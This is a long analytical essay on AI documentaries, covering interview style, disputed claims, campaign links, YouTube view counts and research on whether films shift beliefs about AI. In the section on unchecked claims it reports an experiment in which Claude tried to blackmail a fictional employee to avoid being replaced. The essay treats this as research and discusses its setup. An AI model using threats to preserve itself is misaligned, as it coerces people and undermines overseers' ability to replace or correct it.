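Pulliam-Moore also thinks the interviews look shallow beside later news. By the time the film opened, Altman was being criticized for a deal with the Pentagon, and Amodei had spent weeks refusing to give the Pentagon unchecked access to Anthropic's technology. Roher couldn't have predicted either dispute, but if he had asked each of them which military uses they would refuse, viewers could have compared the answers with what happened.

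Mowshowitz defends the friendly tone by arguing that Roher doesn't have the technical knowledge for a tough interview, so it was better to keep the executives talking as earnestly as possible. That would be persuasive if Roher had worked alone, but Tremper has a background in journalism, had done background interviews with more than a hundred people, and says he had confidential sources among current or former staff at every laboratory. The team knew enough to write harder questions, even if Roher had to read them from a card. They may have feared that an executive would walk out, or simply preferred a different kind of film.

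Roher's opinion of Altman supports the critics. He told Toronto Life that he found Altman the scariest of the three, "extraordinarily good at acting human" and a genius at communicating. Someone like that does well in a friendly conversation, and even Mowshowitz thinks Altman came off about as well as he could have. Roher liked Hassabis best for being thoughtful, humble and a family man. He found Amodei less grounded, perhaps because Amodei has no children, but admitted this was unfair. It is also a sign of how much the film's framing had shaped his judgement, since having children is weak evidence of how carefully someone will test a model.

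The film's defenders say that most people need somewhere to start. Roher calls it a "first date" with AI in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, and the producers use the same phrase. Reviews On Reels' *The AI Doc* (2026), written by a critic who works on AI full time, found some of the questions too basic but praised the film for orienting people who had heard the buzzwords without knowing what they meant. Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, valued it for encouraging people to talk about all sides of the subject. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found little new in it and recommended Hao's book about OpenAI for new material.

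Tremper's father, who is 78 and has never owned a laptop, could explain how the technology works after seeing the film, and few books on AI could have taught him that. This is a good defence of simple explanations, but it doesn't excuse the gentle interviews. Any newcomer can understand the question "You make money if people trust you, so why should I?", and newcomers are the viewers least able to come up with it themselves.

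The interviews put some useful admissions on record, but they also let three executives present themselves as worried, reasonable people without having to defend any of their decisions. The second effect is probably stronger, because viewers see the executives' manner throughout a whole conversation and hear only a sentence or two of admission.

### Claims that nobody checked

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a different criticism of the film in her Techdirt article *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. She argues that Roher gives too much authority to people who predict extinction and doesn't tell viewers about their more extreme proposals. Yudkowsky, for example, has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Leahy has called for a 20-year pause. Yudkowsky proposed the strikes to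 enforce an international ban, which makes the idea less extreme than it sounds. Even so, viewers deciding whether to listen to someone should know what that person wants governments to do.

She also disputes three factual claims. The most important concerns an experiment in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, tried to blackmail a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and Ladish replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts and deliberately set up a situation that pushed the model towards blackmail. Ladish is right that nobody trained or told the model to blackmail anyone, but viewers needed to hear about the setup, because without it they would naturally imagine something spontaneous. Silverstein reported from the premiere that the system learned to blackmail a chief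 executive "because it feared it would be replaced", and did not mention an experiment.

The second claim, from Leahy, is that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI. Those laws do apply, but they mostly deal with harm after a product is in use, and Leahy was talking about what a company must do before it builds one. His claim was a fair exaggeration for the United States when he started making it, but it was wrong for Europe by the time the film opened, because the European Union's AI Act had put duties on the developers of large models.

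Third, Weiss-Blatt disputes Hao's warning that data centres could leave people without drinking water. She cites figures for Maricopa County, a dry part of Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year, about 3% of the 29 billion gallons used by golf courses. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is draining whole regions, though a large data centre can still strain a small town's supply. Weiss-Blatt also notes that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was 4,500 times too high.

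None of these problems ruins the film, and a caption could have fixed each of them. Wang, one of the producers, said the team asked interviewees to "convince me of your view so we can represent it properly". That approach is courteous, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking whether the views are true.

### *Ghost in the Machine*

Valerie Veatch, like Roher, started by experimenting with generative AI. Roher tells Altman in the film that his project began when he played with an image generator and felt both impressed and terrified. Veatch joined a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She recalls in anlen and Cizek, *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, that it produced racial stereotypes and showed a woman in a coffee shop wearing less with each new version of the prompt. She reported this to OpenAI and concluded that the company didn't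 care.

She then read research papers, contacted the people who wrote them and recorded nearly 40 interviews over Zoom. She paid for most of the film herself and used some grant money for archive footage. The film is a 110-minute essay about where the idea of machine intelligence came from.

Its argument begins with Karl Pearson, a leading eugenicist who developed some of the basic methods of statistics around 1900, including some that modern machine learning uses. The film later shows William Shockley, who helped bring the silicon industry to California, proposing on television to pay people to be sterilised. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, describes the term as a way to explain his work to possible funders. Veatch concludes that superintelligence is the latest version of an old, racist idea about ranking minds, and that companies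 use it to raise money.

The history in the film is sound and little known. Bender and Muldowney praise the film for giving viewers time to take it in. They also mock a review that called the film "Already Behind the Times", since changes in companies' marketing don't make history outdated.

But Veatch draws too much from the history. Epidemiologists also use Pearson's methods to link smoking to cancer, and economists use them to measure discrimination, so the methods' origin can't settle whether a present use is harmful. What Veatch saw in Sora is better evidence of bias than anything Pearson believed. McCarthy's reason for choosing a name in the 1950s also doesn't show what computers can do now. Veatch calls it "a lie" that a computer can think and will replace humanity, but that is a claim about technology and, unlike the history, it can go out of date.

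anlen and Cizek also asked her an awkward question. One of the film's speakers wonders why anyone needs AI in anything, so why did she use AI-generated pictures? Veatch answered that they serve as a punchline, such as a dancing jug of Kool-Aid when people talk about superintelligence, and compared this to feminist artists who borrow the style they are criticising. She originally thought viewers would recognise the fakes, but her friends and family couldn't, so she labelled everything on screen "AI" or "NOT AI". The labels are a clever solution, and they also concede that the machine's pictures are more convincing than she had expected.

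Veatch says it is hard to fund films that are negative about technology, because the companies that distribute films are now technology companies. Her experience partly supports this, although Independent Lens, an American public television series, acquired her film in March 2026. A large studio backed *The AI Doc*, but that may be more because of its famous producers than its message, since the film is not very positive about AI companies.

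Roher got interviews with the executives and asked them gentle questions. Veatch didn't need anything from OpenAI, so she could be as rude as she liked, but nobody who builds these systems has to answer her or gets the chance to. Bender is right that Veatch's film contains more research, but viewers will learn more from Roher's about what the people in charge are planning.

### From film to movement

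Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin, helped prompt the making of *The AI Doc*. In the studio's publicity, Kwan says a couple of unnamed men from Silicon Valley made the first approach, but on Harris and Raskin's own podcast he told them, "you guys reached out to us". Wang had already listened to hundreds of hours of the podcast. Tremper joined after Kwan sent him *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Harris and Raskin. Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* also traces the film to Harris's warnings to Kwan.

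In the film, Harris speaks among the pessimists and then returns to describe a narrow path between letting companies do as they like and shutting AI down. Weiss-Blatt argues that his story gradually becomes the film's story, and she has a point. Wang, asking Harris what it was like to watch the film, called him and Raskin "some of the strongest voices" in it. To get the best out of Harris, the producers would put an incomplete view to him and wait for his rebuttal.

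The film seems at first to end on hopeful pictures of babies. Roher then rejects that ending and urges viewers to contact their representatives and support an international treaty. According to Weiss-Blatt, an on-screen code directs viewers to a website that recruits for the Human Movement, the Center's campaign.

The Center called the film's clarity "just the first step" in its release-week post, *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, and asked readers to join the movement. Its web page, *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a policy report and a donation button. One version is headed "From Movie to Movement". The campaign has seven principles, including testing before release, legal responsibility for harm, protection for meaningful work and internationally agreed limits on AI. Its listed allies include the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research, where Hendrycks and Ladish work.

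Weiss-Blatt adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion". The grant shows that Harris isn't a neutral guide between two camps, but not that he is insincere or that any of the money went into the film.

She is less fair about a scene in which Roher hopes AI will help his father, who has cancer, and Harris looks moved. She contrasts this with a 2023 interview in which Harris said he wouldn't have accepted a cure for his late mother if it meant everyone would die a year later. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, and a person can refuse it and still hope for a cure.

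Roher and Harris were still promoting the film together in October 2026, six months after it opened. On Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), broadcast on 8 October after a series of AI-driven hacks and other incidents, Roher said, "I'm really scared", and described struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. Earlier in the year he had described apocaloptimism as the discipline of feeling awe and anxiety at once, but by October he seemed more anxious than awed. Harris compared AI development to an arms race and said it will change when competitors fear that everyone will lose more than they fear losing to one another.

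A film can argue for a treaty without being promotion. It becomes promotion for a campaign when it sends viewers to an organisation that helped bring the film about, and nobody on screen questions that organisation or explains its part. *The AI Doc* comes close to this in its last few minutes. The Center's founders prompted the film and are among its leading voices, and the ending brings the Center members and perhaps donations. But nobody has shown that the Center paid for the film or controlled the edit, and the producers included many people in the film who disagree with Harris.

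The ending therefore works as promotion for the Human Movement, while the rest of the film is closer to ordinary advocacy. The filmmakers could have avoided most of the problem by telling viewers that Harris and Raskin had first brought them the subject, and by linking to several organisations that disagree about what to do. Roher could also have asked Harris who funds the Center, a fair question for the executives too.

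## What the audience figures show

*The Thinking Game* has the largest published audience figure of the four main films, about 302 million YouTube views by February 2026. But this total is a poor measure of how many people watched the film, because a view can be as short as ten seconds and it includes any views that began as advertisements. The figures for the other films are much smaller or missing.

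| Film | Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaGo* | 33,968,308 views | About August 2025 | Playbacks on DeepMind's YouTube channel |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | None published | April 2018 | Streams during Musk's free weekend |
| *The Thinking Game* | 301,913,693 views | By 17 February 2026 | Playbacks on DeepMind's YouTube channel |
| *The AI Doc* | About $1.3 million | Possibly 31 March 2026 | Cinema ticket sales |

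The count for *AlphaGo* comes from Let's Play Index, a site that ranks the videos on YouTube channels. Its list of DeepMind's videos is undated, but it includes videos from August 2025 and not *The Thinking Game*. ROCO Films promotes *AlphaGo* in its catalogue with a much bigger number, "over 280 million viewers worldwide", but those people watched the match, not the film.

### From 200 million to 302 million

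Google released *The Thinking Game* on YouTube on 25 November 2025 (some listings say the 26th). According to Blockchain.News, Hassabis announced on 28 December that it had passed 200 million views in "just 4 weeks", though the film had been out for nearly five. Two days later, Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) put the count at nearly 217 million. Cohen wrote on 16 January that the film was nearing 300 million.

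The February figure has a weaker source, a blog post by a marketing intern at a video search company. But the post, *I'm a 22-Year-Old Intern and This Documentary Made Me Rethink* (Garcia, 2026), copies YouTube's counter to the last digit and gives the only reading here that includes likes (189,405). Marcus Chen, a colleague, had posted identical numbers the day before, so the reading was taken by 17 February, and possibly earlier.

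Cohen's figure is vague, so the daily averages below assume that it means somewhere between 285 and 299 million.

| Interval | Days | Views added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November to 28 December | 33 | 200 million | 6.1 million |
| 28 to 30 December | 2 | 17 million | 8.5 million |
| 30 December to 16 January | 17 | 68–82 million | 4.0–4.8 million |
| 16 January to 17 February | 32 | 3–17 million | 0.1–0.5 million |

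Based on these dates, daily views fell at least sevenfold after mid-January. The real fall was larger if Cohen checked the counter a few days before publication, and smaller if the February reading was old. A reading from 1 February, for example, would allow for up to about a million views a day in the last interval. In any case, the film got more than 90% of its views in its first 52 days.

An audience as large as that of *The Thinking Game* is very unusual for DeepMind's channel and for the film's main subject, AlphaFold. *AlphaGo*, on the channel since March 2020, took more than five years to reach 34 million views. *The Thinking Game* would have passed that total in six days at its early average. The hundred most-watched videos on Let's Play Index's list had about 65 million views between them. One of them, a short film about AlphaFold called *The making of a scientific breakthrough*,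 had 931,701.

The number of likes is also surprisingly low. The rate is

189,405 / 301,913,693 × 10,000 ≈ 6.3 likes per 10,000 views

or one like for every 1,600 views. *AlphaGo* would be the best comparison, but Let's Play Index doesn't record likes. EarlyGame's *Ned Fulmer Is Back on YouTube* offers a rougher one. It reports that a video by Fulmer, an American YouTuber, had a million views and only 885 likes, a rate of about 9 per 10,000. Similar videos by other people had tens of thousands of likes for the same number of views, or several hundred per 10,000. EarlyGame concluded that Fulmer had paid to run the video as an advertisement, though it seems to have inferred this from the numbers. Short videos by internet personalities are also a poor match for an 84-minute documentary, and like counts for films of similar length would be a much better test.

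### How YouTube counts a view

Google's *About YouTube ads and view metrics* defines a video's public view count as the sum of its ordinary, or "organic", views and its views as an advertisement. The public can't see how many of each there are.

According to Google's page, an organic view of an ordinary video counts after ten seconds. But PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, says that YouTube never published a threshold for such views and that the often-quoted 30 seconds comes from the rules for advertisements. Even 30 seconds is only about 0.6% of *The Thinking Game*.

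A company can turn any video on its channel into an advertisement. YouTube might show the film's thumbnail among other suggestions, and clicking it opens the film's own page. Or YouTube might play the film before another video, with a button to skip it after a few seconds. If the viewer lets it run for 30 seconds or clicks on it, Google can charge the advertiser for a view, and the playback can also add one to the public count. The count can therefore include people who were waiting for another video and did not skip the film within 30 seconds.

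YouTube tries to remove false views. Google's *How engagement metrics are counted* says that YouTube may freeze or change a count while it checks that the activity comes from real people, and that it discards low-quality playbacks, such as one person streaming a video in several windows. These checks target fraud and would not remove legitimately purchased views.

A video can play without anyone paying attention to it. *Did Google mislead advertisers about TrueView skippable in-stream ads*, a 2023 report by the advertising research firm Adalytics, found that for years many skippable YouTube ads had run on outside websites and apps in ways that broke Google's standards, including some that played automatically with the sound off. Google disputed the report, which does not cover DeepMind's film, released two years later.

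Counts from different years may not be comparable either. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view as soon as playback begins, according to NewscastStudio's *YouTube changes how views are counted across all video formats* (2026). PPC Land reports that older videos keep their existing totals and that nothing marks where the new method starts. The February total of 302 million views for *The Thinking Game* predates the change, so the new method can't explain it. Any later total will be harder to interpret.

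### Did Google advertise the film?

There is no public evidence that Google paid to advertise *The Thinking Game*, and the company doesn't appear to have said whether it did. The low like rate and the sharp fall in views are consistent with paid advertising but don't prove it.

Advertising would explain why the film got few likes, because most people who see an advertisement were trying to watch something else. It would explain the fall in views if a campaign ran over the holidays and ended in January. It would also explain how a film about protein structures got nine times as many views in three months as *AlphaGo* got in five years, when both had the same director and were on the same channel.

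If people who chose the film had liked it at a rate of 100 per 10,000 views, well below the rate EarlyGame describes for ordinary videos, about 19 million views would have produced all 189,405 likes. That would still be a huge audience for a science documentary. But nobody knows the normal rate for a film like this, so the figure only illustrates how much the like rate could matter and is not an estimate of the real audience.

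The low rate has several possible innocent explanations. Many people watch long films on a television, where pressing "like" with a remote is awkward, and people who haven't signed in can't do it at all. YouTube may also have recommended the film widely without being paid to, or autoplayed it after other videos. Many of those viewers would have left before forming an opinion.

YouTube's counting methods can also change the like rate. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, Geerling describes how counted views on many technology channels dropped from mid-August 2025, while likes and comments held steady. Geerling's own views fell by 40–50% in a month. A drop that size would have raised the like rate, by as much as double, which makes the low rate for *The Thinking Game* a little harder to explain.

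The fall in views is weaker evidence than the likes. Most popular videos lose viewers over time, and this one had its fastest recorded growth between Christmas and New Year, when people had time for a long film. Hassabis called it "perfect holiday viewing", and Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers on 29 December. Even without advertising, views would have dropped in January, though perhaps by less.

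Google could easily settle the question, because YouTube now has a filter that lets channel owners separate paid from organic views, likes and comments, according to PPC Land. Average watch time would be even more useful, because it would show whether people saw the film or only its opening. Hassabis chose to announce the total number of views, which is more flattering and less informative than these figures.

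Many people took that total as proof of the film's appeal. The Express Tribune called it "astonishing" and credited the film's emotional pull. Garcia took the 301 million views as a sign that giving away AlphaFold's predictions had been genius, but the same post describes a boss's warning not to be too impressed by page views, which applies here too. If Google advertised the film, the count would partly reflect its spending and not just public enthusiasm. Such advertising would be legal and ordinary, and some people who saw the film as an advertisement surely watched to the end and enjoyed it.

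### Tickets and streams

*The AI Doc* took about $1.3 million in cinemas, which is between 100,000 and 120,000 tickets at $11 to $13 each. The $1.3 million figure may date from 31 March 2026, four days after the film opened, in which case the final total was higher. These ticket sales cannot be meaningfully compared with the YouTube views of *The Thinking Game*, which are at least 2,500 times as numerous. Someone who buys a ticket has chosen the film, paid for it and usually stayed for all 104 minutes, none of which a YouTube view requires.

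Converting everything to viewing time doesn't solve the problem. Netflix, for example, calculates a film's views by dividing the total hours watched by its running time. By this measure, the 302 million playbacks of *The Thinking Game* could equal between about 600,000 views, if everyone left after ten seconds, and 302 million, if everyone stayed to the end. Even the lowest figure amounts to about 840,000 hours, more than four times as long as the cinema audience spent with *The AI Doc*. But viewers who left after ten seconds would have learned nothing about proteins, while the 100,000 people in the cinema audience would have watched a long argument about the future of AI.

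*The AI Doc* also has a streaming audience of unknown size. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), published on 15 September, says that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" the film. That number refers to people with access to the services, and the announcement gives no viewing figures. Even access was incomplete, as a reader in Australia reported the same day that the film wasn't on Amazon Prime there and that the YouTube link didn't work.

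No audience figure is known for Musk's free weekend. Musk had more than 20 million Twitter followers at the time, but there is no way to tell how many of them started or finished the film. A count of streams would have been hard to compare with ticket sales, because people will start a free film they wouldn't pay to see.

Review scores measure what critics thought of a film, not how many people saw it. By October 2026, 86% of 57 critics on Rotten Tomatoes had reviewed *The AI Doc* favourably, compared with 69% for Paine's film. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gave *The AI Doc* 65 out of 100. The Rotten Tomatoes figure is much higher because it is the share of critics who liked the film, so a mildly positive review counts as much as a rave.

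### When the laboratory's owner also owns the platform

Google owns both DeepMind and YouTube, so it can do things for a film that no independent distributor can. It can release the film free without needing to earn the money back, announce it on its own blog, and feature it prominently on the world's largest video site. It also decides what counts as a view and holds the only detailed records of who watched. Nobody has shown that YouTube's recommendations favoured *The Thinking Game*, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether they did.

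Advertising would also be cheap for Google. If 250 million of the views came from advertisements, at a rough market price of one to three cents each, an outside company would have paid $2.5 million to $7.5 million, more than *The AI Doc* is known to have taken in cinemas. Google would mostly be paying itself, and its real cost would be the other advertisements it could have sold in those slots. PPC Land reports that YouTube earned $11.1 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about $5 million an hour, so $7.5 million is about an hour and a half of advertising revenue.

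Michaël Trazzi made an independent documentary about a hunger strike he had joined outside DeepMind's offices. He budgeted $7,650 for editing and writing in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, and later reported that the video had 87,000 views. *The Thinking Game* had about 3,500 times as many. Trazzi still considers his film a success, mainly because Hassabis said a couple of weeks after its release that he would pause AI development if everyone else did. The timing alone doesn't show that the film influenced Hassabis, but a campaigner may gain more from reaching one chief executive than from reaching millions of people who watch for ten seconds.

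## What people remember and whether films change beliefs

Little in how people now retell AlphaGo's win and AlphaFold's success clearly comes from the films. Most of the details people repeat were in company announcements or news reports before the films came out. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how any of the four main films affected viewers. Studies of talks, headlines and other documentaries suggest that a film could shift beliefs a little.

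### Ten years after Seoul

DeepMind marked the tenth anniversary of the match on 10 March 2026 with an article by Hassabis, *From games to biology and beyond*. He writes that the match "was defined by 'Move 37'", AlphaGo's unexpected move in game two, and that the move proved decisive. The article also covers protein structures, mathematics and AGI, but does not mention the game AlphaGo lost.

The same day, Hassabis recommended the *AlphaGo* film on Twitter, according to Blockchain.News' *AlphaGo Documentary Revisited* (2026). The film has close ties to Google, but its account of the match is fairer and less flattering to DeepMind than the one in Hassabis's own article, because Kohs built the climax around Lee's win.

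South Korean reporters emphasised a different game. On 29 April, at a Google event in Seoul, Hassabis gave Lee a plaque of appreciation. The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) has a photograph of the two men. According to the caption, which doesn't mention Move 37, people remember the match for Lee's "dramatic victory in the fourth game" and for heralding rapid progress in AI. The same caption appears in Nam (2026), *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match*, but both credit the news agency Yonhap, so they count as one piece of evidence.

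That morning, Hassabis (2026) had written on Twitter that it was fun to see DeepMind still making headlines ten years after AlphaGo. He had done much to create those headlines by meeting South Korea's president two days earlier. The Korea Herald's *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade* reported that the two discussed global limits on AI and a basic income. It also said the match had "helped usher in the modern era of AI", which is very close to Hassabis's wording in March. The newspaper may have taken the phrase from DeepMind, but it is common enough that a reporter could have come up with it independently.

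Other people used the anniversary for their own purposes. Ground News' *Lee Sedol marks AlphaGo anniversary with AI collaboration* (2026) collects announcements of an event on 9 March at which Lee demonstrated a product for a software company, Enhans, at the site of the match. In July, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one in a series that International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) called symbolic. (Shin presumably had a head start, because programs like KataGo are much stronger than any professional.) A textbook publisher and a business newspaper organised the series, according to Jeong's *Ten Years After AlphaGo, AI and Humans Meet Again* (2026). An Asia Business Daily column, written shortly before the anniversary year, asked why South Korea had failed to make full use of the "Lee Sedol effect". For these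 writers the match is part of their country's history, and they hardly needed a film to remember it.

Lee's own account varies with the occasion. The DeepMind article quotes him calling AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". In August, the South Korean newspaper Financial News quoted him as saying that he too had lost his job to AI, but that there was no need to panic. Both remarks are advice to people facing AI now, unlike the gratitude he expresses at the end of the film.

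### In classrooms and museums

Teachers and curators have helped keep *AlphaGo* in circulation. AI4K12, which helps American schools teach AI, lists the film as suitable for high school and above and points teachers to a DVD for educational use. In London, the Barbican Centre's *Scene from AlphaGo Movie* links the film to the centre's 2019 exhibition *AI: More than Human*.

AI4K12 and the Barbican describe the film in almost the same words, which AI4K12 attributes to the film's makers. The one notable difference is that AI4K12's version starts the story in "the halls of Cambridge", while the Barbican's starts it in Oxford. Schools and museums can give a film authority, but here they mostly repeated its publicity.

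The same thing happened with *The Thinking Game*. Elon University's *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17* invited students and staff to one of the first American campus screenings, in 2024. It says AlphaFold "solved a 50-year grand challenge in biology", without the qualifications many scientists would add. It also quotes Kohs as saying that much of the scientific jargon went over his head, so he filmed furrowed brows, puzzled looks and bright eyes instead. Students who saw the film may therefore remember what a discovery feels like more clearly than how AlphaFold works.

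A good teacher can make up for this, and the AI 101 course page questions whether DeepMind had any breakthrough insight. But resource lists and invitations show only that people could watch a film in class, not how many did or what students remembered a month later.

### Where the familiar details came from

If a detail was already well known before a film came out, the fact that people still repeat it doesn't show that the film had any effect. Most of the details that recur in 2026 were already well known before the films came out.

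Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016), a Reuters report, celebrated Lee's win in game four on the day it happened. Cade Metz of Wired paired Move 37 with Lee's Move 78 by the day after the match ended, more than a year before Kohs did so on screen. Founding Fuel's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Se-dol*, also written around that time, stressed the match's symbolic value and compared it to Garry Kasparov's 1997 loss to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

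| Detail | Before the films | In the films or their publicity | Later example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go has more positions than the universe has atoms | Google's announcement, January 2016 | Synopsis of *AlphaGo* | Hassabis, March 2026 |
| AlphaGo succeeded a decade early | DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, January 2016 | Tribeca's listing for *AlphaGo* | Lee, 2024 |
| Move 37 | News reports, March 2016 | Turning point of *AlphaGo* | Hassabis, March 2026 |
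| Lee's win in game four | Fortune, March 2016 | Climax of *AlphaGo* | The Korea Times, April 2026 |
| AlphaFold solved a 50-year-old challenge | DeepMind's announcement, November 2020 | Publicity for *The Thinking Game* | Hassabis, March 2026 ("cracked") |

Three of these five details started with Google or DeepMind. Even Lee, one of the two players, now tells the story partly in DeepMind's terms. He wrote on Google's blog that he learned only later of the second detail, that scientists had expected AI to need another decade.

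Minocher argues that the news media relied on company publications to explain AlphaGo, and so spread the idea that it was superhuman. He also describes how IBM promoted Deep Blue in 1997 as a step towards developing drugs and identifying DNA, partly because people might have thought it trivial to spend so much on a board game. *The Thinking Game* follows a similar pattern when it moves from Go to medicine.

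Details found only in a film would be better evidence of its influence. *AlphaGo* has several, such as the laptop on which the team seems to carry the program to Seoul, or the researchers' fear that it would become "delusional". The anniversary coverage described above contains neither. Some scholars also later wrote, wrongly, that Lee went out to smoke after Move 37, so the film did not leave them with the correct order of events.

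Even so, a film can reinforce details it didn't originate, especially for people who were too young to follow the match. It may also affect which images people remember more than which facts. But Google also supplied pictures to the press independently of any film. The photograph of Lee in Fortune's report was a Google handout, and The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*, an article about his regrets in 2024, used a screenshot credited to Google DeepMind.

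Retelling also introduces errors that may not come from a film. Blockchain.News describes AlphaFold as predicting structures with "over 90 percent accuracy", which misreads the contest's scoring system. A chart label in Hassabis's Nobel lecture could prompt the same mistake, so the film is only one possible source.

All of this shows how executives and journalists tell the story. Ordinary people could remember something quite different, and finding out would require asking them.

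### Frightened before the film

The AlphaGo match itself strongly affected some people. In *Us vs. Them* (2017), Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about their changing views of AI during the match in Seoul. They tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human, and feared it might come back as a threat to their existence.

Twenty-two interviews can't show how common these feelings were, but the interviewees were almost certainly reacting to the match and its coverage, not to the film. Oh and colleagues published the research 11 days after *AlphaGo* premiered and had looked up their online sources the previous September. Someone who surveyed viewers after the premiere might have found the same fear and wrongly attributed it to the film.

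### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about two weeks before *The AI Doc* opened, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the danger of human extinction. He had written a book on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main pessimists in the film. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience.

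*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an event's audience with the same questions at the start and the end. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. For one question, they chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

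| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before.) Across the whole group, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because the answer ranges were wide and it moved up one range. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times.

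The audience was already unusually worried. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for a similar question, although it didn't ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. Afterwards, 96% agreed. A poll taken only afterwards would have made the talk look far more persuasive than it was, and a survey of people leaving *The AI Doc* would have the same problem.

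The study has no comparison group, and the speaker helped to write it. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard an hour of argument for them. The pattern by familiarity is plausible, but Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had already known. People who had just changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much before. Small tests of news articles and short videos about AI risk have found similar rises immediately afterwards, but they have the same weakness.

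Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading about AI safety, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. They rated an excerpt by Stuart Russell the most favourably of the readings. Russell also gives some of the best explanations in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, so that film would probably affect newcomers more than people in the field.

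### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Emily Bender and other critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

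People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support Bender's argument, but the result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

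This is good evidence that frightening people about the future doesn't stop them from caring about the present, but it is weaker evidence about films. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a director has to decide how to use 104 minutes, and a viewer may contact a politician about only one subject. Reading five headlines is also very different from watching a feature.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become concerned more readily when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this view. If they are right, some of the most motivating material in *The AI Doc* is in its third part, which one critic found too hurried.

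### Can a documentary change minds?

Polonski (2018), in *AI trust and AI fears*, describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI before and after watching fictional films, including *The Terminator*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Optimists became more enthusiastic and sceptics more guarded, whether the film showed a good or a bad future. Polonski gives no sample size or figures, so this result deserves little weight, but averages could hide an effect of this kind. If half of a film's viewers became much more worried about AI and half much less, the average would suggest that the film had no effect.

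*Content that's as good as contact?* (Ankori-Karlinsky, Blair and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence. It reports a trial of a 50-minute documentary about a workshop where Democrats and Republicans talked to one another soon after the 2016 election. The filmmakers wanted an independent evaluation to help them argue for wider distribution.

The researchers randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans to five groups. One group watched the full film, and another watched an equally long nature documentary about migrating wildebeest. Two groups saw different five-minute versions, and the last saw nothing. The nature documentary let the researchers compare two groups that had both spent 50 minutes watching a film and received the same pay.

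About five days later, people who had watched the political film were 0.14 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than those who had watched the wildebeest film. At that difference, a typical viewer of the political film would be less hostile than about 56% of the other group. The political film also raised the share of people who followed a link to the organisers' newsletter by 7.7 percentage points, but it didn't make viewers more likely to donate.

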